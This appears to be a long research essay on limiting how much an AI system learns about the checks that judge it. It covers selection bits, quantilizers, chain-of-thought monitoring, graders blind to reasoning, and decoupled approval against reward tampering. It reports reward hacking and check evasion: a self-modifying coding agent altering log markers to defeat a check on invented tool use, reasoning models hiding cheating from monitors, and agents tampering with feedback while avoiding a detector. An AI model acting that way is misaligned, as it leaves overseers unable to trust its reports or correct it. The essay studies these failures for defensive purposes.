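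Another of their tasks was to install a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. The agents' score reached the maximum almost at once. They then devised harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods, and they did the same when the researchers repeated the run. The researchers considered this by far their most successful experiment. Two runs of one task are thin evidence, but they fit the case for one-way information flow, since an agent can't pursue a higher score once it has reached the maximum.

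Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* describes a July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the agents turned to understanding the system that would score them.

Of the remedies, withholding data loses the most effectiveness when the scorer is an approval predictor. Unlike new mathematics problems, new candidates don't come with a correct answer, so people or a second predictor must judge them, and may have the same blind spots as the first predictor. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

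Chen and colleagues ran one experiment close to this situation. Twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model, and another 12 spent a week training a 72-billion-parameter one. Petri's AI judge now supplied the score, and a separate check rejected any model that refused too many harmless requests. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap to a perfect safety score but failed this check, and the best submission that passed closed only 22%. On the larger model, 12 rejected submissions outscored the winner. All 12 had refused too many harmless requests, and the top four had also become worse at school arithmetic.

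The separate check exposed the problem because the researchers had set a limit on refusals in advance, expecting agents to make models look safer by having them refuse more. Both winning models only just passed that limit.

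## Evolved coding agents and a hidden check: what selection alone passes on

The strictest form of one-way information flow is to send the screened system no scores at all, rather than a limited number. But if the developer builds the next version from what passes the screen, for example by fine-tuning a generator on the approved designs, selection still passes on information about what the predictor approves. Similarly, moths inherit camouflage through selection without learning what birds can see.

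### How much survival reveals

Let Q(x) be the share of design *x* in the generator's output, a(x) the chance that the predictor passes it, and *q* the overall pass rate. The share of *x* among the survivors is then

P(x) = Q(x) · a(x) / q

Because a(x) is at most 1, screening can make a kind of design at most 1/q times as common as it was before. A screen can therefore shift the distribution by at most log₂(1/q) bits, the amount for plain screening, even if its verdicts vary.

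At a pass rate of 1 in 1,000, one round of selection can make a flaw at most a thousand times more common, an increase of about 10 bits. Suppose one design in a billion has a flaw that the predictor never catches. After one round, at most one survivor in a million has the flaw. If the developer retrains the generator to match the survivors and selects again at the same rate, the limit rises to one in a thousand, and after a third round every survivor could have it. Twenty rounds allow up to about 200 bits, a factor of 10⁶⁰, so the limit no longer rules out any flaw that the generator could realistically produce.

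The actual shift could be much smaller. If the predictor applied the same standard every round, nearly all the retrained generator's designs would pass, and later rounds would filter out almost nothing. Each round adds 10 bits only if the predictor keeps the top thousandth of a new batch that still varies. But retraining can also push the generator further than the formula allows, because the formula assumes the new output exactly matches the survivors. A model fine-tuned on unusually long reports might write reports longer than any of them.

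### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves and those that score better get more chances to produce successors. The name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change helps. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change on programming problems.

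Each agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The search starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and the parent writes a modified version of its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks. The software adds it to the archive if it can still edit code and discards it otherwise. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, 51.3% of new agents passed this check, so it provided about one bit of selection per round.

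Scores matter when the software picks parents. An agent that solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working offspring gets a weight of

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Before either has offspring, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks is about ten times more likely to be picked as a parent than one that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working offspring, its advantage almost disappears. This keeps the search from concentrating on one family, and even weak agents keep some chance of becoming parents.

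After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%.

Agents also got advice based on their results, so the design was not strictly one-way. Before each modification, a separate model read a log of one of the parent's failed attempts, along with the benchmark's private tests, and proposed an improvement. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of agents memorizing the private tests.

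One of their comparisons suggests that the advice achieved little without selection. A version that always modified the latest working agent, whatever its score, reached only 23% on SWE-bench. That version also couldn't return to an earlier agent after a bad change, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection. Always modifying the best agent gave 39.7%, so variety in the archive mattered as well.

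### A check the agents could not read

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to reduce false claims of tool use. After a long conversation, the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and result. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

The run lasted 150 rounds and scored each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, an agent could earn one point for showing no invented tool use, then a second if the model used tools every time the agent called the model. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A separate function looked for those markers in the model's own text, where they would mean the model was imitating a tool.

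The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. But the agents could still read and edit the markers, which were in their own code, although they had been told not to change them. One agent changed the code to record tool use in a different format, without the markers. The check then found nothing, and the agent got a perfect score of 2.0 although the problem remained. The best honest agent scored 1.67. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the text.

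The language model may not have been trying to defeat the check. The new code looks like an ordinary change of log format, and a comment in it describes the change that way. Selection has the same effect either way, because agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The successful cheat was only two modifications away from the starting agent. If one agent in 150 happens to make such a change, about seven bits of selection are enough to find it.

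Zhang and colleagues say, without giving figures, that this kind of cheating was more frequent when they did not hide the checking functions. Hiding them seems to have helped, but the check still relied on records the agents produced themselves. An approval predictor that judges a plan from the screened system's own description has the same weakness, because the system can change the description without learning anything about the predictor's code.

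### Successors that also evolve the judge

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) surveys 31 works from 2025 and 2026 on self-improving agents and the software around them. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, scores an agent partly by its descendants, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a measure of how productive a whole family of agents is. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Zhang and colleagues had kept the archive and the rule for choosing parents outside the agents' control.

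Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the judges evolve too. Their system includes AI reviewers that grade code and scientific papers, so a reviewer works as an approval predictor. The search runs in stages, and one frozen reviewer grades all the work in each stage. At the end of a stage, a rival reviewer replaces it only if the rival does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that people had accepted or rejected.

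Iacob and colleagues also kept validation results from the part of the system that edits the agents, though it could request results on training tasks. The search used the validation results to choose which agents and reviewers to favour, so those results could influence later agents only through selection. On a third set of tasks, which the search did not use, the best coding agent solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for the best agent from a search with fixed evaluation.

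The search chooses between agents by using a cautious estimate of each one's success rate, the 5th percentile of a probability distribution for that rate. An agent that passed all three of its tests gets an estimate of 47%, while one that passed 80 out of 100 gets about 73%. This gives a short lucky streak less weight, but an agent that reliably defeats the check would still get a high estimate after enough tests.

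When a new reviewer takes over, the system erases the scores that depended on the old one but keeps the agents and their code, including anything that spread because the old reviewer scored it highly. Iacob and colleagues partly addressed this by testing later reviewers on papers the old reviewer had accepted and rewarding them for rejecting those papers. The resulting reviewers were equally strict with human-written and machine-written work.

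Their approach also brings coders closer to the reviewers that judge them, because both develop in one shared workspace and can reuse each other's code. In two coding experiments, 83% and 90% of accepted changes affected code that both used. Sharing code made the search more efficient, but it also lets a coder and its reviewer inherit the same fault. For paper writing, Iacob and colleagues report that acceptance by a panel of AI reviewers rose from 21.8% to 40.5%. The result doesn't show whether people would have liked the papers better.

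### Evolution and reinforcement learning as channels

*Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* considers how much information natural selection can put into a population. If two parents have 16 children and only two of the children reproduce, seven-eighths of the possibilities are eliminated, which is three bits of selection. The essay estimates that selection in mammals provides roughly one bit per generation, for all the genes under selection together.

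The physicist David MacKay (2002) addresses this question in a chapter of his information theory textbook, using a model in which a genome is a string of G bits and fitness is the number of correct bits. Each generation, the fitter half of the offspring survives. If mutation alone supplies variation, the population gains at most about one correct bit per generation. If parents also mix their genomes, the gain per generation can be roughly proportional to √G, because good changes from separate family lines can end up in the same individual.

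A similar speed-up might be possible for coding agents. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience, so an improvement found in one family can benefit the others. A trick that fools the judge could spread in the same way.

The standard estimate for reinforcement learning comes from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Policy-gradient training gets one score per complete answer, or about one bit of information if the reward is either right or wrong. Supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate a text, supplies information in proportion to the number of words. Thinking Machines estimated that when answers are thousands of words long, reinforcement learning supplies about a thousand times less information per word than supervised learning.

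Their experiments fit this estimate. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Adjusting only 3 million added parameters worked as well as adjusting the whole model.

| Process | Bits |
|---|---|
| One generation of mammals | about 1 |
| One screening round that passes half the candidates | 1 |
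| One screening round that passes 1 in 1,000 | about 10 |
| Twenty such rounds with retraining | up to about 200 |
| Thinking Machines' mathematics run, 320,000 answers | up to 320,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, 5.3 million answers | up to 5.3 million |

The screening figures measure how far the distribution of outputs has moved, while the reinforcement learning figures count the information in individual verdicts, and the two can be very different. If a predictor passes 500 of 1,000 candidates, the distribution moves by one bit, but a full list of the verdicts contains up to 1,000 bits. If it passes only one, the distribution moves by about 10 bits and the list contains about 11. A policy-gradient trainer can use every verdict. In the strict one-way design, the next generation gets only what can be inferred from the survivors, though 500 survivors may reveal a good deal about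 which outputs the predictor tends to pass.

The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much training changes a model's behaviour. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning works when a single bit may be the only feedback on an answer hundreds of thousands of words long. It notes that supervised training on the same answers isn't dramatically more efficient, even though they contain far more bits. Most of those bits are probably of little use to a model that wrote the answers itself. A success also provides more information when successes are rare. Learning that an answer was a one-in-a-million success provides about 20 bits, while learning that it failed provides almost none.

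### When the outer loop overtakes the inner one

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant judged outer-loop selection weaker than in-loop search because it happens less often. We can use the formula for survivors to estimate when it is weaker.

Suppose a system considers a million designs and proposes the one that its own model of human approval ranks highest. This can make a kind of design at most a million times as common, a factor of about 20 bits. An audit applied to successive versions reaches the same factor after the following number of rounds, if each version inherits the features of the last survivor:

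| Pass rate in each round | Bits per round | Rounds to reach 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0145 | about 1,380 |
| 90% | 0.152 | about 132 |
| 50% | 1 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.97 | about 2 |

Human engineers who review a dozen versions of a transit system and pass most of them apply far less than 20 bits of selection. At a 90% pass rate, 12 rounds come to 1.8 bits, which can make a flaw at most 3.5 times as common. Kumar and Garrabrant's claim holds comfortably for a project like the one they described.

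Automated development can run thousands of rounds. Zhang and colleagues estimated that testing an agent on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench but only $5 on Polyglot, where they used a less expensive model. At $5 a test, 1,380 rounds of testing would cost $6,900. Over that many rounds, even an audit that passes 99% of versions could exert as much pressure as the million-design search, and no human team would have to read the results.

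A flaw can spread without guaranteeing an agent's survival. Suppose a flaw makes an agent 10% more likely than the others to survive each round. The odds that an agent has the flaw then grow by a factor of 1.1 per round, which compounds to a factor of only 2.6 after ten rounds but about 13,800 after a hundred. A flaw that started in one agent in a million would be in half the population after 145 rounds. In a small population, it might never appear, or it might die out by chance before it spread. Selection for useful features also competes with selection for flaws, because only a limited number of agents can survive each round.

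The two loops can also work together. A system that models human approval can search for convincing designs within each round, and the audit then selects the versions that do this best. A capable language model proposes the mutations in these systems, so a clever way around a check may appear much sooner than it would if the mutations were random.

### Capping the total amount of selection

If too much selection is the danger, the developer can limit it. Jessica Taylor proposed a way in a 2016 paper on "quantilizers". A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution*, such as the plans a person might plausibly choose. It ranks those plans by expected value, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one of them at random instead of taking the best.

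Quantilizers are meant to benefit from optimization without going to strange extremes. In an example from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary *New paper* (2015), an AI system told to reduce cancer rates might do so by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to pick such a plan if it is very rare in the base distribution, even if it scores highly.

Taylor's guarantee follows from the limit on survivors. If harm c(x) is never negative,

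E_P[c] = Σ P(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(x) c(x) = (1/q) E_Q[c]

Picking from the top 10% therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10, and picking from the top 1% by at most 100. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful or how the scores are wrong. According to MIRI, quantilization gives the highest expected value of any strategy with the same limit on harm.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, because taking the best of 1,000 designs makes no kind of design more than 1,000 times as common. Its choice ranks at the 99.90th percentile on average, while the quantilizer's random pick from the top thousandth averages the 99.95th. The quantilizer gets slightly better results under the same limit, but needs more candidates.

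For an approval predictor, suppose that a generator blind to human approval produces one bad but convincing design in every 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion). After 20 bits of selection, such designs make up at most 2²⁰/2⁴⁰ of the survivors, or just under one in a million. The developer could apply those bits in one round that keeps one design in 2²⁰, or in 20 rounds that each keep half, with faithful retraining between rounds.

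The price of the cap is a lower score. If the predictor's scores follow a bell curve, the average score of the surviving designs is:

| Total selection | Average score, in standard deviations above the generator's average | Limit on convincing bad designs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 3.4 | 1 in a billion |
| 20 bits | 5.0 | 1 in a million |
| 40 bits | 7.2 | none |
| 200 bits | 16.5 | none |

Going from 20 bits to 40 raises the average score by 2.2 standard deviations but removes the guarantee. That is a bad choice if the predictor's highest scores are unreliable, as they were in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But the cap limits rare excellent designs just as much as rare harmful ones. If only one design in a trillion would be a breakthrough, a developer who stops at 20 bits will probably never see it.

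The cap also has to cover the whole line of descent. According to MIRI, quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and repeated screening has a similar problem because the limits multiply. A developer who uses 10 bits of selection in one round and retrains on the survivors has only 10 bits left for all later versions combined. Returning to the original generator resets the count, provided nothing learned from the abandoned versions influences the new ones. If retraining exaggerates the survivors' features, adding up the pass rates will underestimate how much of the cap has been used.

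The guarantee also depends on how common harmful designs are before any selection. To show with 95% confidence that they are no more common than one in 2⁴⁰, a developer would need to examine about 3.3 trillion blind designs without finding one, using a judge that none of them could fool. Harmful designs may be much more common from a generator that models human approval. In the transit example, 5% of that generator's designs were bad but convincing, and at that rate the guarantee fails after little more than four bits of selection.

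## Graders that are not allowed to read a model's reasoning

Query limits and caps on selection restrict what a screened system can pick up from an approval predictor. Developers of reasoning models also use a rule that restricts what goes into the predictor. A reasoning model writes a *chain of thought*, its working in ordinary language, before it answers. During reinforcement learning, automated *graders* score the model's attempts. Some graders are programs that run tests, and others are language models that act as reward models by judging whether people would want the result. Under the rule, a grader has access to the model's answer and actions, such as the commands it ran, but not to its chain of thought.

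The rule helps keep the chain of thought useful as evidence for a separate *monitor*, usually another language model, which reads it for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. For example, an edit to a file may look like an honest repair, but the reasoning may show that it was meant to get past a test. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. The monitor's verdicts don't count toward the reward, so training doesn't directly favour reasoning that looks innocent.

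### The experiment behind the rule

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model they had trained on programming tasks. It learned to cheat on some of them by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. A weaker language model that read this reasoning caught much more of the cheating than one that saw only the actions.

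The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. This prevented some cheating, but enough training overoptimized the verdict, and the model went on cheating without revealing its intentions, so the monitor missed much of it. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to apply strong optimization pressure directly to chains of thought, even if that means accepting a somewhat worse model that they can monitor.

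Four months later, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this way of overseeing models may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their development decisions affect it.

### What a blind grader leaves unchanged

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what the rule can achieve in the ideal case. Write *c* for the chain of thought and *y* for the answer. Training multiplies the old probability of each combination of *c* and *y* by a factor that depends on its reward. If the grader sees only the answer, every chain of thought that leads to the same answer gets the same factor, which cancels out when we look at that answer alone:

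π(c | y) = π_ref(c | y)

Among the attempts that end in a particular answer, each chain of thought is as common as it was before training. If three-quarters of the attempts that cheated in a particular way mentioned the cheating before training, the same fraction will mention it afterwards, even if fewer attempts cheat that way. When the grader reads the reasoning, the factor also depends on *c*, so it no longer cancels.

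For an example with invented figures, suppose half of a model's chains of thought mention an improper shortcut. The model takes the shortcut 90% of the time after mentioning it and 30% of the time otherwise. A grader gives 0 to any attempt in which it recognizes the shortcut and 1 to all others, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.2. The best policy then depends on what the grader can see and what training can change:

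| | Attempts that take the shortcut | Share of those that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 75% |
| Grader recognizes the shortcut only when the reasoning mentions it | 28% | 2% |
| Grader recognizes it from the answer, and training can change anything | 1% | 75% |
| Grader recognizes it from the answer, but training can change only the reasoning | 33% | 13% |

The second row resembles the result Baker and colleagues got. In the third, the model cheats little and its reasoning stays as candid as before, which is the result the rule is meant to produce. In the last row, most of the candour disappears even though the grader never sees any of the reasoning.

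### Pressure that reaches the reasoning through the answer

The last row is an extreme case of *spillover*, in which rewards for the answer change the reasoning. The policy gradient explains part of it. The model writes the chain of thought first and then an answer that depends on it, so the update for each attempt has two parts:

r(y) ∇ln π(c) + r(y) ∇ln π(y | c)

The first part makes a chain of thought more likely when its answer scores well, whether or not the grader saw the reasoning. In the example, attempts that mention the shortcut score 0.1 on average and the others 0.7, so training makes mentioning it less common. The second part makes the model less likely to take the shortcut after either kind of reasoning. If the habit of taking the shortcut is hard to change and the wording of the reasoning is easy to change, the result will be closer to the last row than to the third.

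Spillover can also happen because the same weights produce both the answer and the reasoning, so a change that makes answers more polished or more cautious may do the same to the reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that researchers have observed training on outputs affecting the chain of thought. It considers it very plausible that this effect matters more than the small amounts of accidental grading that developers have reported.

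Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models reveal much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He guesses that this is largely because training in effect optimizes the reasoning. He thinks the models don't strongly distinguish between the space for thinking and the space for answering, and sometimes think in the answer, so a grader that reads the answer also reads some of the thinking.

Two remedies follow from the formula. A developer could leave out the first part for some rewards, so that a penalty for an unacceptable answer adjusts only the answer, while a reward for solving the problem still adjusts both the reasoning and the answer. The model would then learn less about how to reason its way to an acceptable answer. The developer could also use separate weights for reasoning and answering, so that changes to one don't automatically carry over to the other. This would require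 training and running two models. The reasoning model would still learn to write whatever leads to high-scoring answers unless the developer also withheld those scores from it.

### Training runs that broke the rule by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that they mistakenly gave graders access to models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects Anthropic's cases. In the largest, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. The same error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without being noticed. An earlier error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, concentrated near the end of training. Graders had also seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about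 whether it wanted to prevent this.

Redwood considered these incidents a sign of inadequate processes, but noted that Anthropic's claims about risk did not rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring. It also praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the same mistake. OpenAI then built an automated system to look for such errors and found them in its own earlier runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts.

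OpenAI checked whether the grader's access to the models' reasoning had done damage. The access had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and OpenAI's monitorability score for the models stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the monitorability score was unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

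Redwood's reviewer, who saw an early draft of OpenAI's report, mostly agreed with its analysis and said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models. The reviewer thought there was still perhaps a 3% chance that the models had learned to leave signs of dangerous goals out of their reasoning.

Both of OpenAI's tests could easily have missed such a change. Suppose a model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the scores of only those attempts. It would then penalize 15 attempts in a million. (The review's figure is ten times as high because of an arithmetic error.) The grader's average scores and an overall measure of monitorability would barely change. But the reviewer guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, the short units of text that models process, and 15 millionths of that is 150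 million tokens.

OpenAI also described experiments that trained on chains of thought and checked whether features of them changed. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models, and the training still did not change the features. The reviewer found this convincing for the features OpenAI had tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare admissions of a bad goal might respond to training at a very different rate.

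Developers can check whether graders see a model's reasoning before this affects the model. Redwood suggested reading exactly what the graders receive in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples contain the reasoning, the chance of missing the problem this way is about one in 4,000. At 1.5% the chance is 22%, and at 0.01% it is 99%. To catch rarer errors, Redwood suggested changing only the reasoning in an attempt and seeing whether the score changes, which software can do for a very large number of attempts. Redwood estimated that a reasonably reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

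### A less monitorable model

OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training, published in September 2026, include a rule against showing a model's step-by-step reasoning to automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, and OpenAI expects to revise them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

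Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had reported that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in a test of more than 13,000 tasks, Astra altered its chain of thought as instructed 60.9% of the time on medium-length reasoning, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking.

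These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it hides anything in normal use. OpenAI said that its findings came largely from such adversarial tests and that Astra was better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is encouraging, but if the flags depend partly on reading the reasoning, a less monitorable model would get fewer even if it behaved no better.

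OpenAI already had a policy against grading chains of thought, so the decline probably has other causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined two indirect measures of monitorability. One is how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, since a model that can do this can leave more out of its chain of thought. This ability improved with some architecture changes and with lower *perplexity*, meaning the base model predicted text better. The other is how well the model can control its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase this control. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Hiding the reasoning from graders does not counter the effects of better pretraining or a new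 architecture.

Model architecture was already a subject of public dispute. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers in Astra. Looped Transformers pass their internal results through the same layers several times, which lets them do more computation without writing anything down. Several experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until people could not read their models' reasoning at all.

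Reinforcement learning doesn't always make reasoning less informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested several families of models trained on problems with checkable answers. Monitorability sometimes improved early in training, depending on how varied the training data was and whether it included instruction-following tasks. Improvements in reasoning did not reliably make the models more transparent. The researchers attributed the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt, and found less evidence that the models had come to rely more on what they wrote. A chain of thought can therefore become a better guide to a model's behaviour without having more influence on it.

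OpenAI has since begun to measure monitorability directly, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that it does so during training and before deployment. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for shared capability thresholds for AI companies, with monitorability as the main criterion for crossing the first one. The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which OpenAI's own study links to the loss of monitorability. But perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures.

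### The case for letting graders read the reasoning

Hiding a model's reasoning from a grader can make the grader's judgements worse. The information that makes a chain of thought useful to a monitor would also help a grader tell a sound answer from a lucky or dishonest one, especially in long research tasks where the final report shows little about how the model reached its conclusions. When a grader misses cheating, it rewards the cheating, and the model learns to cheat more.

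In the invented example, if the blind grader can't recognize the shortcut from the answer, it gives every attempt full marks, and the model keeps taking the shortcut in 60% of attempts. A grader that reads the reasoning reduces this to 28%, so a developer who cares only about reducing cheating should choose that grader.

But that choice also makes the remaining cheating harder to find. Attempts in which the model takes the shortcut without mentioning it rise from 15% to 27% of all attempts, and a monitor that relies on the reasoning would find the shortcut in only about 0.5% of attempts. The developer would probably conclude the problem was nearly solved. With the blind grader, the same monitor would find the shortcut in 45% of attempts, which would give the developer a strong reason to stop and fix the task or the grader.

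A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of reading a model's reasoning without using it in the reward. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring for misaligned actions, with alerts that can pause a run automatically. Engineers who respond by repairing a faulty task put little pressure on the wording of the reasoning, but if they keep discarding versions of the model whose reasoning raises alarms, they select for reasoning that doesn't. This pressure is usually weaker than that from a reward on every attempt, but it adds up over successive versions.

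In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) challenge the idea that developers should leave the reasoning untrained. Their method adds a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, measured by mutual information. This stage uses no monitor, so the model has no verdict to satisfy. They tested the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less monitorable, in one case because the model was trained against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models without such damage, the method helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

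A chain of thought can have high mutual information with a model's answer without revealing the model's motive. If a model has four equally likely answers, a chain of thought that narrows them to two provides one bit about the answer, and one that states the answer provides two bits, the maximum. Stating the answer lets a monitor predict what the model will do, which may be enough to stop a harmful action, but it might not show why the model chose that answer.

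## Cutting the path from outcomes back to training: decoupled approval and MONA

A system that acts in the world can raise its score by changing whoever or whatever does the scoring. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, give the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's reported satisfaction. It could raise that satisfaction by becoming more useful, or by gradually shifting the user's preferences toward ones that are easier to satisfy. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages both, because it reinforces whatever led to a high score. A query budget or a withheld gradient may slow the tampering but doesn't remove the reward for it.

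Two designs from DeepMind try to remove that reward by keeping the effects of the system's own actions out of the scores used to train it. Both still send those scores back to the system, so information doesn't flow only one way in either design.

### Asking about an action that the system doesn't take

Ramana Kumar, who had co-written *Thoughts on Human Models* the year before, was one of the two lead researchers on decoupled approval. In this design, the policy draws two actions independently at every step. It carries out one, *a*, and the approver evaluates the other, *k*. Training then makes *k* more or less likely, depending on the evaluation.

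Let δ(k) be the approver's true opinion of *k*, and let c(a) be the amount that carrying out *a* adds to the recorded score. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c(a)) ∇ln π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ln π(k)] + E[c(a)] · E[∇ln π(k)]

The corruption splits off into its own term because *a* and *k* are independent. That term is zero, because probabilities always add up to one:

E[∇ln π(k)] = Σ π(k) ∇ln π(k) = Σ ∇π(k) = ∇1 = 0

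Only the true approval remains. In ordinary training, *a* and *k* are the same action, so the corruption doesn't factor out of the expectation. It contributes E[c(a) ∇ln π(a)], the gradient of the average corruption, and training therefore pushes the policy to corrupt its scores more.

Suppose an assistant tampers with its score 20% of the time and works the rest of the time. The approver gives work a 1 and tampering a 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes next. Let θ be the log-odds of tampering. In ordinary training, the average update to θ is 0.2 × 0.8 × (10 − 1), or 1.44, so tampering becomes more common. With decoupling, it is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0 − 1), or −0.16, the same as if tampering added nothing to the score. The added 10 cancels out only on average. Single updates range from −2.2 to 8, so training needs many of them.

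### When the corruption doesn't cancel

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every possible query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. They say it would fail for a *self-aggrandizing* action, which raises the score specifically for queries about itself. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that people are better off when assistants persuade them of things. The user's approval would then rise for persuasion but not for other actions.

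If tampering in the example adds 10 only when the query is also about tampering, a query about tampering scores 10 one time in five, or 2 on average, compared with 1 for a query about work. The slope becomes 0.2 × 0.8 × (2 − 1), or +0.16, so decoupled training makes tampering more common. If the assistant had started out tampering less than 10% of the time, the average score for tampering queries would have been below 1, and training would have made tampering less common. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a guarantee might still hold if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they left the proof to future work.

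The query can also corrupt the approval. A person or model has to read it, and a plan worded to mislead that reader gets a higher score even if no one carries it out. Decoupling doesn't protect against this, because the corruption depends on *k*.

### Scores stored in movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback. The agent can change that feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then opens a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

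They tried decoupling with policy gradients and with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the best.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning on ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Q-learning on approval, one step at a time | 26% | 9.5 |
| The same, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on approval, one step at a time | 18% | 13.4 |
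| The same, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Q-learning on true rewards, out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% probably comes from bumping into blocks. Decoupling brought the policy-gradient agent down to that level. But much of the improvement had already come from training on approval one step at a time. Agents trained this way tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they didn't go looking for blocks.

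Directly penalizing tampering did not prevent it. The researchers trained a detector that caught every tampering episode by an agent absent from its training data, then added the detector's output to the reward. A new agent trained on that reward tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without setting off the detector. Baker and colleagues' reasoning model later learned to evade its monitor in much the same way.

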